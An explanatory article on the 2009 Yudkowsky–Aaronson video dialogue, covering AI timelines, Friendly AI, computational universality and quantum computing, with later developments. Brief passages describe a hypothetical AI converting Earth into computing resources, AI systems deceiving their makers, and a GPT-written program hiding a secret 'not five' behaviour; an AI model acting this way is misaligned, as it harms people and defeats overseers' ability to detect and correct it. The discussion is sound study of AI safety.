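# The 2009 Bloggingheads.tv dialogue between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson

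## The conversation, its speakers and the surviving record

In August 2009 Bloggingheads.tv published a 58-minute video conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They spent the first half on artificial intelligence: when machines might surpass people, what quantum computers would add, and where such machines' goals would come from. The second half concerned the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the view that every outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. In the comments on *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson later told a reader that Yudkowsky considered many-worlds and the case for a coming singularity (the transformation of civilization by smarter-than-human intelligence)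 as settled as evolution, a view Aaronson did not share.

### The two speakers

Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute and was a research fellow there, according to the notes for a podcast interview he gave that autumn, *October 28, 2009 Episode* (2009). The institute's early plans had been practical and included Flare, an open-source programming language meant for building AI. According to a short history that Stephen Harris, a hostile commenter, pasted into a comment on Aaronson's post, the institute launched Flare in July 2001 and dropped it within a year, after its analysts decided that inventing a language was a sign of not understanding the theoretical problem. By 2009 Yudkowsky was much better known as an essayist. Largely self-taught, he wrote at length about human reasoning, AI and quantum physics, first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson,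 and then on LessWrong, a community site that grew out of it.

Aaronson had taken the ordinary academic route. MIRI (2013), formerly the Singularity Institute, listed a doctorate from Berkeley and postdoctoral posts, including one at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, before his job at MIT. His field was computational complexity, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and he worked especially on what quantum computers can and cannot do. According to Aaronson's *Archive for August, 2009*, he chaired a panel in Princeton on 25 August about the obstacles to proving results about Boolean circuits. The audience asked about P versus NP, or whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

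In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Aaronson recalled studying AI for a year or two in graduate school, around 2000. Even then he thought machine learning would probably affect the world sooner than quantum computing would. But the field put him off because he could not make clean mathematical statements that answered the questions he cared about, as he could in quantum computing.

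Aaronson and Yudkowsky knew each other through their blogs. Aaronson started his, Shtetl-Optimized, in 2005, and told Filan that he had been in contact with Yudkowsky's circle almost from the start. He, Yudkowsky and Hanson read one another and shared many readers. Aaronson said that he had neither wholeheartedly endorsed nor dismissed the circle's worldview, which centred on the danger from AI. He had expressed his doubts about the timing in a 2008 essay, "The Singularity Is Far".

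Yudkowsky's readers may have influenced the pairing, or at least anticipated it. Earlier in 2009, in *With whom shall I diavlog?*, Yudkowsky asked LessWrong readers whom they would like to see him talk to on Bloggingheads. The suggestions included Daniel Dennett, Douglas Hofstadter, Richard Dawkins and the cartoonist Scott Adams. One reader proposed Aaronson, and two others seconded him. Another mentioned that Aaronson was asleep in their house at the time. One of the seconders remembered Aaronson joking that he would rename his blog "Wallowing in Bias" and use it to answer posts on Overcoming Bias.

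One reader in that thread wanted a guest from outside the community, arguing that a conversation with Hanson would only repeat what the blogs already contained. Another thought the best discussions came from people who shared most of a worldview but differed sharply on a few critical points. Aaronson fitted the second description better than the first.

### Four terms

*Human-level AI* is a machine that can do the intellectual work a person can do. Building one is difficult because that work is so varied. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that by 2009 a free chess program on a $300 computer could beat any human player. Such a program still could not drive a car or follow a conversation, so it was not human-level in this sense.

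*Superintelligence* is a stronger term, meaning an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The two men did not disagree about whether such an intellect could exist. Aaronson told Filan that he saw no reason to think the human brain was the limit of what physics allows, since mundane things such as its energy supply and the width of the birth canal had constrained it.

*Singularity* has the least settled meaning of the four terms. It generally means a proposed future point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms civilization, but writers attach different arguments to the word. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, its best-known popularizer, extrapolated from the steady exponential improvement of computers to predict when it would happen. Yudkowsky based his argument on self-improvement. In a passage that Harris copied into the comments on Aaronson's post, Yudkowsky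 imagined designers starting with a complete mind made of crude components. The mind could use whatever intelligence it had, however slight, to improve those components, which would make it more intelligent and better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky called such a system a "seed AI".

A person can accept one of the two arguments without the other. Someone might think Kurzweil's dates absurd and still expect that an AI able to redesign itself would improve very quickly, whenever it arrived. Dennett had called the singularity possible in principle but implausible in the near future. A reader in *With whom shall I diavlog?* objected on roughly these grounds, saying that Dennett seemed to have read Kurzweil and not Yudkowsky.

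*Friendly AI* was Yudkowsky's name for a powerful AI whose goals its makers have built to be good for humanity. Mitchell Porter, another commenter on Aaronson's post, explained the worry behind it with an AI whose only goal is to optimize some mathematical function. More computing power would help it do so, and matter can be turned into computing power. If the AI works this out, it has a reason to convert the Earth and everyone on it into a computer, even without malice. Evolution gave people many competing values that restrain one another, and Porter wrote that the designers of an AI would have to build in something equivalent by hand.

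Porter later qualified the example. He thought it unlikely that a program built only for mathematics would start to model the physical world and itself within it, and he worried more about systems designed from the beginning to act in the world. Yudkowsky did not assume that the institute would solve the problem of Friendly AI. The topics of the podcast *October 28, 2009 Episode* included his estimate of the chance of success and the dangers of reaching AI by evolving software instead of designing it.

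### Bloggingheads.tv and the August recording

The journalists Robert Wright and Mickey Kaus launched Bloggingheads.tv in November 2005 as a site for long conversations between two people, mostly about politics and science. The site called these conversations "diavlogs", a blend of "dialogue" and "video blog". In *Bloggingheads and the Old Challenges of New Tools*, Zimmer (2009), a science writer who had taken part, explained that the two speakers talked by telephone while filming themselves, then uploaded their recordings. Viewers saw the two videos side by side. Zimmer liked that guests could talk for an hour instead of squeezing their points into soundbites.

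The recording method was a little fragile. When Yudkowsky talked with the writer Will Wilkinson, a technical mistake stopped the video at 47:37 and only the audio ran to the end, as he reported in *BHTV: Yudkowsky / Wilkinson*. In the Aaronson dialogue, Aaronson had trouble with the light because the sun set while he was speaking. Yudkowsky had also appeared opposite Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of AI enthusiasm, in a conversation that LessWrong's readers discussed in *BHTV: Jaron Lanier and Yudkowsky*, so he came to the Aaronson dialogue with some practice.

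The video was online by Sunday 16 August 2009, when a LessWrong reader posted a link to it, and Aaronson announced it on his blog the next day. Its full title was "Percontations: Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Mechanics". Percontations was a separate series from Science Saturday, the Bloggingheads series that drew much anger that summer for giving airtime to a creationist.

A LessWrong commenter was repelled to find that the John Templeton Foundation, a charity that funds work on the border of science and religion, had sponsored the dialogue. The commenter was probably right about the money. According to the foundation's *Project to Foster Intellectual Humility and Counter the Psychology of Tribalism*, the foundation had supported Wright's previous site, meaningoflife.tv, in the early 2000s. Two weeks after the dialogue, the biologist Jerry Coyne wrote in Why Evolution Is True's *Sean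 Carroll and Carl Zimmer quit Bloggingheads for promoting creationism* (2009) that the foundation had once funded Bloggingheads too. But neither account mentions Percontations, so the claim that the foundation sponsored this conversation depends on the commenter's word. Aaronson did not mention a sponsor when he announced the video.

Bloggingheads divided the recording into six segments.

| Starts at | Length | Title on the site |
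|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 9:47 | When will we build the first superintelligence? |
| 9:47 | 7:46 | Why quantum computing isn't a recipe for robot apocalypse |
| 17:33 | 3:13 | How to guilt-trip a machine |
| 20:46 | 8:07 | The evolutionary psychology of artificial intelligence |
| 28:53 | 8:43 | Eliezer contends many-worlds is obviously correct |
| 37:36 | 20:39 | Scott contends many-worlds is ridiculous (but might still be true) |

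The dialogue's six segments total 58:15. The first four (28:53) cover AI, and the last two (29:22) cover the many-worlds interpretation. The final segment, on Aaronson's objections to many-worlds, is by far the longest.

The site, not the speakers, wrote the titles, partly to attract viewers. "Ridiculous" is a poor guide to Aaronson's view, because in the comments on his post he credited many-worlds with having led to quantum computing.

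### What survives of it

Bloggingheads kept its old conversations online for a long time. In March 2026 the site still had a page, with an audio download, for Cohen and Loury (2009), a conversation from December 2009. Three volunteers, Ethan Dickinson, Daniel Kokotajlo and Rick Schwall, transcribed the Aaronson dialogue in 2013, and MIRI announced the transcript in *New Transcript*. MIRI had already cited the dialogue in its own essay on when AI would arrive.

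The rest of the record is writing about the conversation. In a four-sentence post on 17 August, Aaronson said that the conversation was mostly about the singularity and many-worlds, and he linked to the discussion already under way on LessWrong. He apologized for the sunset and added in brackets, "I apologize if Eliezer and I agreed too much".

Aaronson's readers left 96 comments, many of them about other things, with long stretches on chess endgames that defeat computers and on whether Google or the new Wolfram Alpha was better at answering factual questions. Aaronson replied six times. One reply was a joke. In the others, he explained why he thought both subjects were worth arguing about, addressed two technical questions about quantum mechanics, defended Yudkowsky against a reader who disliked his manner, and said why he no longer worried about the mind-body problem. These replies are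 the closest thing to a commentary by either speaker, and Aaronson wrote most of them soon after the conversation.

Aaronson's later comments are not a record of what he said on camera. When a reader complained that neither man had mentioned decoherence, the process by which interaction with the environment stops large objects from showing quantum interference, Aaronson answered that he had talked about it but could not remember whether he had used the word.

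The LessWrong thread drew 102 comments. Its readers knew Yudkowsky's arguments well, and several were disappointed to hear him repeat them. One viewer who sided with Aaronson noticed that Yudkowsky had acted more as an interviewer, asking about subjects he had already written about at length. Commenters in both threads paraphrased particular moments, sometimes giving times, but only a viewer named Steve gave a direct quotation with an exact time. He copied down a sentence of Aaronson's from 25:02, in the fourth segment, about how intelligent people still find themselves pushed towards food and sex.

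The account of the arguments below is based on this written material and Aaronson's 2008 essay, not on the video or transcript. Apart from the sentence at 25:02, the quotations from both men are therefore things they wrote, or said on other occasions, and may be more careful or more blunt than what they said in August 2009.

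## How far off human-level AI is, and whether to prepare early

The dialogue opened with the question of when anyone would build a superintelligence. According to accounts of the conversation, Yudkowsky answered one to ten decades, or between 2019 and 2109, and Aaronson answered a few thousand years. Aaronson's estimate is the better documented of the two. Under his post, a viewer called null was incredulous that matching human intelligence could take more than 1,000 years, while another, Job, thought even thousands of years was too low because a machine would still have to check its ideas by experiment, which is slow. One viewer was glad to hear Yudkowsky give timescales at last, even incredibly vague ones.

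Both men thought that physics allows a superintelligence, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to build one and whether anyone in 2009 could know how hard.

### Five reasons not to worry yet

Aaronson had made his case in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), written after he read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicts the transformation by about 2045. He gave five reasons for not devoting his life to the subject. The most important was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions, which they would probably have to settle first. Theoretical computer scientists often meet problems, such as P versus NP, that they can state perfectly but have no idea how to solve. They learn to look for an easier problem that they would have to solve first, and not to predict how long the hard one will take, because even the best mathematicians of the past could not judge how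 far they were from results such as Fermat's Last Theorem. This is a good argument for working on something else, but it fits poorly with a forecast of thousands of years, since it implies that nobody can tell whether the answer is far away or close.

Aaronson also thought that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way why it was the wrong one. He could not say what discovery would make uploading a brain to a computer look foolish, but he trusted the absence of counterarguments less when looking further ahead. He asked whether anyone before 1950 had written a prediction about the 21st century that did not now seem mostly quaint. A commenter named David suggested *Anno Domini 2000*, an 1889 novel by Julius Vogel, a former prime minister of New Zealand. In the novel, women hold many of the highest offices, everyone travels by air, and politicians have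 instant messaging devices fitted to their desks.

He also argued from comparative advantage. He saw little worth saying about the singularity, and others were already saying it well, so he could leave the subject to them, as most people leave asteroid collisions to a few specialists.

Then there was the Doomsday Argument, which treats a person's place in the sequence of all births as if it were a random draw. If humanity or its successors had billions of years ahead of them, nearly everyone would live later than we do, and it would be surprising to find ourselves so near the start. After reading the rebuttals and the replies to them, Aaronson kept the argument only as a check on optimism. A commenter called Moodworves tried writing it out with Bayes' theorem:

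P(singularity | pre-singularity) = P(pre-singularity | singularity) × P(singularity) / P(pre-singularity)

The left side is the chance that a singularity will happen, given that the observer lives before it. The first term on the right is small, because in a world with a singularity most observers live after it. But the result also depends on the denominator, the overall chance of being a pre-singularity observer, which Moodworves did not know how to define. Michael Vassar, who later ran the Singularity Institute, added that the future might contain a few enormous minds instead of a vast population, in which case our early position would not be surprising. Either way, the argument is about how many beings will ever live, so it does not provide a date for AI.

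The last reason was Aaronson's own experience. At 12 he tried to write a program in BASIC that would learn to converse like a person and obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He finished the user interface but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. At Cornell he programmed soccer-playing robots and learned much more about passing a ball than about intelligence. He concluded that AI was making exciting progress but still had a very long way to go. If forced to guess, he wrote, he would call human-level AI "a slog of many more centuries or millennia".

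Vassar thought this guess of centuries or millennia came close to contradicting Aaronson's point about changing goals. He could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia. In response, Aaronson restored a phrase he had cut from his first draft, about "the obvious potential for black swans along the way". Black swans are rare, unforeseen events that change everything. Aaronson explained that his estimate assumed there would be none, and that this was far from a safe assumption, but he did not say how likely it was to hold.

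He was more definite about technology in general, and predicted in the comments that the 21st century would, by most measures, bring much less technological change than the 20th. He thought the average American's life had changed far more between 1900 and 1950 than between 1950 and 2000, that individual processor cores had stopped getting much faster, and that people had retreated from the Moon after the landings instead of founding colonies.

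### Atomic energy and AI's "key"

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Aaronson's essay. He did not defend Kurzweil, and agreed that the steady improvement of computer chips was no guide to when AI would arrive, because AI depended on research breakthroughs. But he thought Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance for knowledge. Astronomers know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, so they can be fairly sure there is no clever shortcut, but nobody understood intelligence that well. People who do not know how to build an AI will feel that the problem is very hard, and will take that feeling as evidence that the solution is a long way off.

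Yudkowsky applied the same standard to optimists. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010. In an imaginary dialogue Yudkowsky wrote decades later, his own character tells Moravec that this prediction sounds very difficult to get right.

Yudkowsky's historical examples were flight and atomic energy. He wrote that each looked fifty years off or impossible a hundred years before it arrived, and looked exactly the same five years before. Aaronson answered that he had never claimed much positive knowledge, only the kind of probabilistic guess that a good Bayesian cannot avoid making. He also disputed the history. He said physicists in the 1930s quickly saw that a bomb was feasible, but only by turning a whole country into a uranium-enrichment factory, as Niels Bohr had put it. They could not foresee the war that would make a country do it, he said.

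Citing a biography of the physicist Leo Szilard that he had just read, Vassar objected that most physicists had thought a nuclear chain reaction impossible as late as 1939. Einstein and Enrico Fermi were among the doubters. Aaronson's next reply to him was about nanotechnology, which ended their exchange on atomic energy.

Vassar's point is stronger. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, and Fermi's team ran the first reactor four years later. Before the discovery, physicists had no sound way to judge how far off atomic energy was, as Yudkowsky had claimed. Once they knew about fission, they could quickly estimate the remaining work, as Bohr's remark about factories shows. Aaronson's account therefore fits the few years after the discovery, and it would apply to AI only if researchers had already made the equivalent discovery.

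Aaronson suspected that most of the disagreement lay in Yudkowsky's phrase "AI's key". He did not think AI had one. He compared AI to cancer or climate change, a problem with "a million little keys" that open doors onto more little keys. If he was right, AI would have no equivalent of fission and would not arrive suddenly. He conceded that someone might discover a key the next year, but said that a message from extraterrestrials or a plague that ended civilization might also come then. He could not assign probabilities to all such events, so he worked on what seemed interesting or important and tried to keep listening.

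William Newman, another commenter, thought several keys might be enough. He guessed from the number of genes that control the layout of a baby's brain that a machine able to learn like a baby would be no more complicated to design than the Unix operating system. In his view, useful designs usually followed within about ten years of affordable hardware. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right, the hardware would arrive by about 2018 and the design around 2028.

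Aaronson later described evidence that bears on both pictures. In *Will AI Destroy Us?* (2023), a discussion with Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he pointed to GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. OpenAI had used one method, training on most of the text on the open internet, and the same system could write code, solve school mathematics problems and compose poetry, though OpenAI hadn't optimized it for any of these. Marcus interjected that it did none of them very reliably. Still, this looks more like one key than a million. On the other hand, Aaronson told Filan that the main ideas, neural networks and the standard way of training them, were already familiar when he was a student in 2000. The field had lacked scale, graphics processors, the data on the internet and a newer network design called the transformer. That makes several keys, though not many, and by 2008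 researchers already had the oldest of them but didn't know how much it would make possible.

### Copying a brain instead

Robin Hanson accepted most of Aaronson's essay but rejected its conclusion. In *Aaronson on Singularity*, Hanson (2008) agreed that AI written by hand was very hard and far off. He expected human-level AI to come instead from whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain in detail and run an accurate copy on a computer, without needing to understand intelligence. He thought this likely within about half a century.

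He wanted policymakers to take it into account, not more people working to make it happen. He thought it deserved more attention than the depletion of Medicare's trust fund, Chinese military dominance or even global warming. He also thought more study could reduce the ignorance that Aaronson complained of, but most academics found the subject too silly to study.

Aaronson gave a partial answer in his own comments, recommending an article by the physicist Richard Jones on the tiny machines that enthusiasts hoped would scan brains from inside. Jones argued that such machines would have to work in the heat and wet of the body, so their designers would more or less have to reinvent molecular biology. Aaronson concluded that they would face the same task as AI researchers, catching up with three billion years of evolution. The objection applies more to scanning a living brain than to slicing and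 imaging a preserved one, which another commenter, KaoriBlue, thought was close to good enough for parts of the visual cortex.

### Whether early work could help

One of Aaronson's readers, Jay, argued that it was safer to assume the singularity was close, because people would get only one chance at it. Aaronson answered that if it was many centuries off, nobody could know how to prepare, or whether the preparations would do more harm than good.

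Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who shared Yudkowsky's concerns, replied that this took the long wait for granted. Engineers can usually repair a design after it fails, but he argued that they could repair a superintelligence only if they had built it to allow repairs, so a failure to get it exactly right the first time would be permanent. Aaronson said he understood the argument and was asking how much thinking at such an early stage would help. Nesov answered that no one knew it was an early stage. If someone made the key discovery in a year or in five, the world would have to rely on whatever preparation people had already done, and there was not yet even a research community that understood the problem.

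Nesov's argument about timing is good, but it does not show that anyone in 2008 could have done useful work, which is what Aaronson doubted. Mitchell Porter came closer to addressing this. He thought Yudkowsky had partly reduced the goal to a few precisely stated problems. If people and machines both maximized a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, then making an AI friendly would mean ensuring that its function stood in the right relation to everyone else's. Porter admitted that human minds probably do not divide neatly into a utility function and a problem-solver, so even the problem was not yet fully stated.

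A year later, in the comments on the dialogue, Aaronson said he would find Yudkowsky's preoccupation reasonable in someone who believed both that the singularity was near and that present actions had a fighting chance of affecting it in predictable ways. Such a person, he wrote, would be sensible to be "really, really obsessed with the singularity", but he doubted both claims.

According to one viewer, Aaronson objected in the dialogue to the idea that nine people in a basement could solve Friendly AI, because science does not progress that way. The viewer agreed, arguing that if Friendly AI required a lot of new mathematics, a small isolated group would have little hope, since mathematicians all over the world build on one another's work.

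According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky later said that the project did not necessarily have to be MIRI's own. But he had never had much hope of going to an unrelated project 30 years later, when it was about to destroy the world, with results that would make its AI safe. He thought its builders would need to have worked from the beginning with far more concern for safety than any AI project then showed. This position no longer depends on a small team in a basement, but it still requires early work, because if safety has to be designed in from the start, someone has to know how to do that before the dangerous system exists.

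### After GPT

In 2022 OpenAI asked Aaronson, by then a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, to spend a year on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He was sceptical at first and wondered why the company wanted a quantum computing theorist. He accepted partly because GPT and the image generator DALL·E had amazed him. He worked partly on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a language model's output so that others can recognize the text as machine-made.

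Aaronson told Filan in 2023 that he had stayed away from AI safety because it had neither a clear mathematical theory nor data. He thought scientists needed at least one of these to discover their mistakes and make progress. Quantum computing had theory for decades before it had interesting experiments, and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had vast amounts of data but almost no theory. AI safety resembled theology to him, since it consisted of reasoning from first principles about a being far more powerful than its makers. GPT had changed that, because people could misuse it for cheating, propaganda and spam, and researchers could find out which safeguards worked.

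Aaronson said it was "a huge irony" that he and Yudkowsky had "literally switched positions" on the value of safety research. Yudkowsky had spent decades urging everyone who could do the research to join in, but now said that humanity was doomed and might at best die with more dignity. Aaronson, who had kept his distance, now thought it was a good time to start. Filan replied that by dying with dignity, Yudkowsky meant trying to solve the problem. Aaronson accepted this and agreed that in Yudkowsky's calculus, raising the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% would be worth the effort, but he thought many people who heard the message would simply give up.

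With that correction, "switched positions" overstates the change. Yudkowsky had lost hope that the work would succeed, but he still wanted people to do it. Aaronson was following the rule in his 2008 essay, to look for an easier question on the way to the hard one. He had found some of these easier questions in AI safety.

Whether researchers will meet those questions along the way depends on how dangerous abilities appear. Filan suggested to Aaronson that the frightening problems might arise only in systems clever enough to anticipate their makers and deceive them. Aaronson granted that if AI went abruptly from harmless to secretly plotting, "it sounds like we're doomed". He thought it more plausible that deceit would develop gradually, like other skills, with clumsy attempts first. His example was a number-sorting program written by GPT that was supposed to treat the number five differently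 without anyone noticing. It contained a condition named "not five" that was true when the number was five. He compared GPT's skill at deceit to a preschooler's, and expected researchers to be able to study each stage as it appeared.

Yudkowsky told Aaronson and Marcus that same year that the new researchers were solving little problems because they could not solve the big ones, and that the little solutions would not scale. He wanted an international treaty to put the chips used for training AI into licensed, monitored data centres and to ban training runs for anything more powerful than GPT-4. Countries would have to be ready to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. Aaronson accepted that ordinary science might not have enough time to work, but he was not ready to threaten airstrikes because he feared causing one catastrophe while trying to prevent another. In another interview, Yudkowsky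 said that alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its makers intend, would not be solved in a few years, and that he would put his hopes in enhancing human intelligence.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. They discussed it with the podcaster Sam Harris in an episode listed alongside *The Race to AGI and Quantum Supremacy*, a podcast interview with Aaronson.

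None of the three men in the 2023 discussion gave a firm date. Marcus thought machines would surpass people in 10, 50 or 100 years, or conceivably a thousand. That range includes all of Yudkowsky's from 2009 but falls short of Aaronson's few thousand years. Aaronson said that if someone had asked him 20 years earlier where AI would be in 2023, he would have got a lot wrong, and that his only defence was that almost everyone else would have too. He was now confident that AI would largely define the century, which is hard to reconcile with a wait of millennia and even harder to reconcile with his 2008 prediction of a century of slower technological change.

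Aaronson did not become a follower of Yudkowsky, but when a podcast host titled an interview with him "Against AI Doomerism", he said in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* that his views were a bit more complicated than that. In 2024 Hyman Rosen, commenting on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, made a version of Aaronson's own old argument, that it was useless to plan for machines with general intelligence before any existed because no one knew how they would behave. Rosen also dismissed the scientists who were worried. Aaronson replied only to the remark about scientists. He said that "full Yudkowskyism" and the view that AI needs no guardrails were both minority positions among experts, and that he had noticed at least some correlation between how worried experts were and how accurately they had predicted where AI would be.

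## Computational limits and the goals of machine minds

Near the end of his 2008 essay, which is mostly about how long AI will take, Aaronson wrote that he had "real trouble" with the idea that superintelligent minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. He based this objection on the theory of computation. It is unclear whether he repeated it in the dialogue, though one LessWrong reader linked to the essay as support for the two men's first disagreement.

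### The argument from universality

The argument begins with a case where one kind of machine can do something another cannot. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, like the controller of a turnstile. It cannot check whether the brackets match in formulas of unlimited length, because it has to count the unclosed brackets and eventually runs out of states. A Turing machine, the model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, also has an unlimited tape to write on, so it can do this easily.

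Aaronson replied that we know it is a mistake to expect a further kind of machine to surpass Turing machines in the same way. Extra tapes or processors make a Turing machine faster, but they do not let it compute anything new. Above a modest threshold, every machine can simulate every other, a property computer scientists call computational universality. The claim that no physically buildable machine can compute more is a version of the Church–Turing thesis. It is a claim about the world, not a theorem, but no one has found a counterexample.

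The argument also requires humans to be above the threshold. A person with enough paper and patience is, because they can carry out any program's instructions one at a time. Turing based his machine on a human clerk working this way. Without the paper, the premise fails, because a brain has limited memory and is, strictly speaking, a very large finite automaton.

If this is right, a superintelligence differs from us only in speed. Aaronson imagined a human who thought 10,000 times faster than we do. Such a person would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes, and we would need about 14 months to follow an hour of that person's thinking. He concluded that we could still understand history after a singularity, but only "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

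Aaronson allowed for larger differences in speed as he returned to the argument. In the comments on the essay, he was willing to accept creatures that ran a million times faster than he did. Some years later, he conjectured that for every AI that can physically exist, there is a constant *k* such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran *k* times slower. He mentioned that the physicist David Deutsch had argued for something similar in *The Beginning of Infinity*. Aaronson allowed that *k* might be around 10^20, in which case following one second of the machine's thought would take about three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe.

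This is compatible with what he told Filan on AXRP in 2023, that the brain is probably not the limit of intelligence. He thought humans had reached a qualitative limit on the kinds of things a mind can express, but were nowhere near the quantitative limit.

### Following a mind and understanding it

A LessWrong commenter who read the version with *k* agreed that superintelligences are Turing machines, but suspected that the argument might prove too much. A well-trained, immortal dog working at high speed could simulate Mathematica, which does calculus, so by the same reasoning the dog could understand integrals. The commenter did not know whether Aaronson would accept this conclusion.

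The dog is a good objection because it separates carrying out a computation from understanding it, which the argument treats as the same thing. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second, and a patient person works through its calculations by hand at one position a minute. After nearly two years, the person has reproduced one second of the program's computation. Universality guarantees that they can get the program's move this way, but they may have no idea why the move is good, beyond the fact that the calculations produced it.

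The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese, and concluded that computers do not understand anything either. Aaronson rejected this, writing in the same essay that once machines argued for their rights with originality and wit, Searle's "denialism" would look like xenophobia. The usual reply to Searle is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man and rulebook, not to the man alone. By the same reasoning, when a human simulates a superintelligence on paper, the understanding belongs to the simulation and not to the human. The reply therefore poses a difficulty for Aaronson's argument about humans comprehending machine minds.

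Instead of relying on simulation, he could argue that people given enough time invent concepts that compress a long calculation into something they can hold in mind, and that they teach those concepts to others. A dog cannot do this however long it lives. This is a much better reason to think humans are special, but it is a claim about human learning that Turing's results do not establish. There might be ideas that no human could compress enough to grasp, even with unlimited notes, because thinking more slowly does not increase the number of things a person can consider at once.

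Michael Vassar found a different problem with the threshold. Aaronson had used the Church–Turing thesis to put post-singularity creatures in the same class as himself for the Doomsday Argument. Vassar objected that this class would include brains the size of Jupiter but exclude many humans. He asked whether Aaronson really thought that knowing some mathematics most people didn't made him like a Jupiter brain and them like dogs. Aaronson joked that when he learned the union bound, a basic rule for estimating probabilities, he could feel his brain expand to the size of Jupiter, which does not explain where the threshold is.

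Even if every superintelligence were comprehensible in principle, people would still have to deal with it in real time. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's could spend more than a year planning while its opponents held an hour's meeting. Being able to understand the machine eventually would help a historian with a complete record and millions of years to spare, but it would not protect someone who has to decide what to do before the machine acts.

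The difference in speed between two minds can also grow with the size of the problem. A clerk looking for a name in an unsorted list of a million may have to read every entry. If the list is alphabetical, a clerk who keeps halving it needs only about 20 steps. For a trillion names, the first clerk may need a trillion steps and the second about 40. Aaronson's *k* stays constant because his human copies the AI's method. A human who thinks in the usual way could fall further behind as the problems get bigger, so being "merely" faster can include having much better ideas.

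Bram Cohen, a programmer who commented on the dialogue, thought there was plenty of room for better ideas. He argued that a species needs only a little symbolic reasoning to build a civilization, and that because ours is doing so for the first time, we probably have little more than the minimum. He also guessed that the step from an ant's brain to a frog's was large and the step from a frog's to a human's fairly small. If he was right about reasoning, the human brain is a poor guide to how well a physical system can reason, whatever it can simulate.

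### What quantum computers would add

The second segment of the dialogue was called "Why quantum computing isn't a recipe for robot apocalypse". Quantum computers do not violate the Church–Turing thesis, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, although the best known methods can take exponentially longer. So the question is how much faster they would make an AI.

In Y Combinator's *Scott Aaronson on Computational Complexity Theory and Quantum Computers*, Aaronson complained that people expect quantum computers to have abilities that researchers do not think they would have, because popular accounts often say the machines try every answer at once and pick the best. He explained that quantum mechanics assigns a number called an amplitude to every possible outcome of a measurement. An amplitude farther from zero makes an outcome more likely, but unlike a probability, an amplitude can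 be negative or even complex.

The programmer can put a quantum computer into a combination of all possible answers, but measuring it then gives one of them at random, which is no better than guessing. To do better, the programmer must arrange for the amplitudes leading to wrong answers to cancel while those leading to the right answer add up. Some problems, most famously factoring large numbers, have a structure that makes this very effective.

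Quantum computers offer a smaller gain on problems with no known structure. Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996, searches *N* possibilities in roughly √*N* steps. For example (this one is not from the dialogue), an ordinary computer running a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to try all 2^100 possibilities for a password. A quantum computer running at the same speed would need about 2^50 steps, or 13 days.

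Doubling the length of the password brings the search time back to 40 trillion years, since the quantum computer must then take 2^100 steps. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better than Grover's when all it can do is test candidates. A quantum computer therefore cannot create intelligence by searching blindly through every possible program, because even small programs are thousands of bits long.

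One LessWrong viewer doubted "the halved doubling time for quantum computers", a phrase that suggests how the speakers treated the subject. It fits Grover's algorithm. If a machine can take *s* steps in the time available, an ordinary search covers *s* possibilities and a quantum search covers about *s*². When *s* doubles, *s*² quadruples, so the number of possibilities a quantum search can cover doubles twice as often. The viewer objected that quantum computers were not doubling regularly in 2009 and seemed stuck on decoherence. A forecast based on this mathematics would depend on regular doubling, though the mathematics itself does not.

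Aaronson had quibbled with what Kurzweil wrote about quantum computing in *The Singularity Is Near*, but praised him for not basing any conclusions on it. Yudkowsky's argument from self-improvement does not depend on quantum computers either. If brains do not use quantum computation, ordinary hardware is enough for human-level AI, and a quantum speedup is neither necessary for the danger nor a protection against it.

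### Hard problems and capable machines

Computational complexity limits every possible mind. If P does not equal NP, as nearly all experts believe, then no superintelligence running on ordinary computers has a fast method that solves every instance of problems such as scheduling or satisfiability. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values meets a given list of conditions. Greater intelligence would not remove this limit, just as it would not let a machine send signals faster than light.

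But the limit concerns the worst cases as problems grow, and a mind can be extremely capable without solving those, which humans cannot solve either. The commenter null said that satisfiability programs had become a billion times faster in 15 years. John Sidles, another of Aaronson's readers, described the trend as "provably hard is practically easy". He pointed out that chess generalized to boards of any size provably requires exponential time, yet computers play the ordinary game superbly.

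A commenter named Stas disagreed about how far this went. He thought computers still missed structures that humans notice, such as a fortress in chess, a defence that the stronger side can never break. But in the first position on the page he cited, players had believed for decades that the game was drawn, until an analysis in 1994 proved a win. When he described another position from memory, Sidles used a database of solved endgames to confirm in under a second that it was a draw. Stas answered that adding a few pawns would take the position outside the database. His general point about structure was reasonable, but a weakness of the chess programs of 2009 was not a limit on machines in general.

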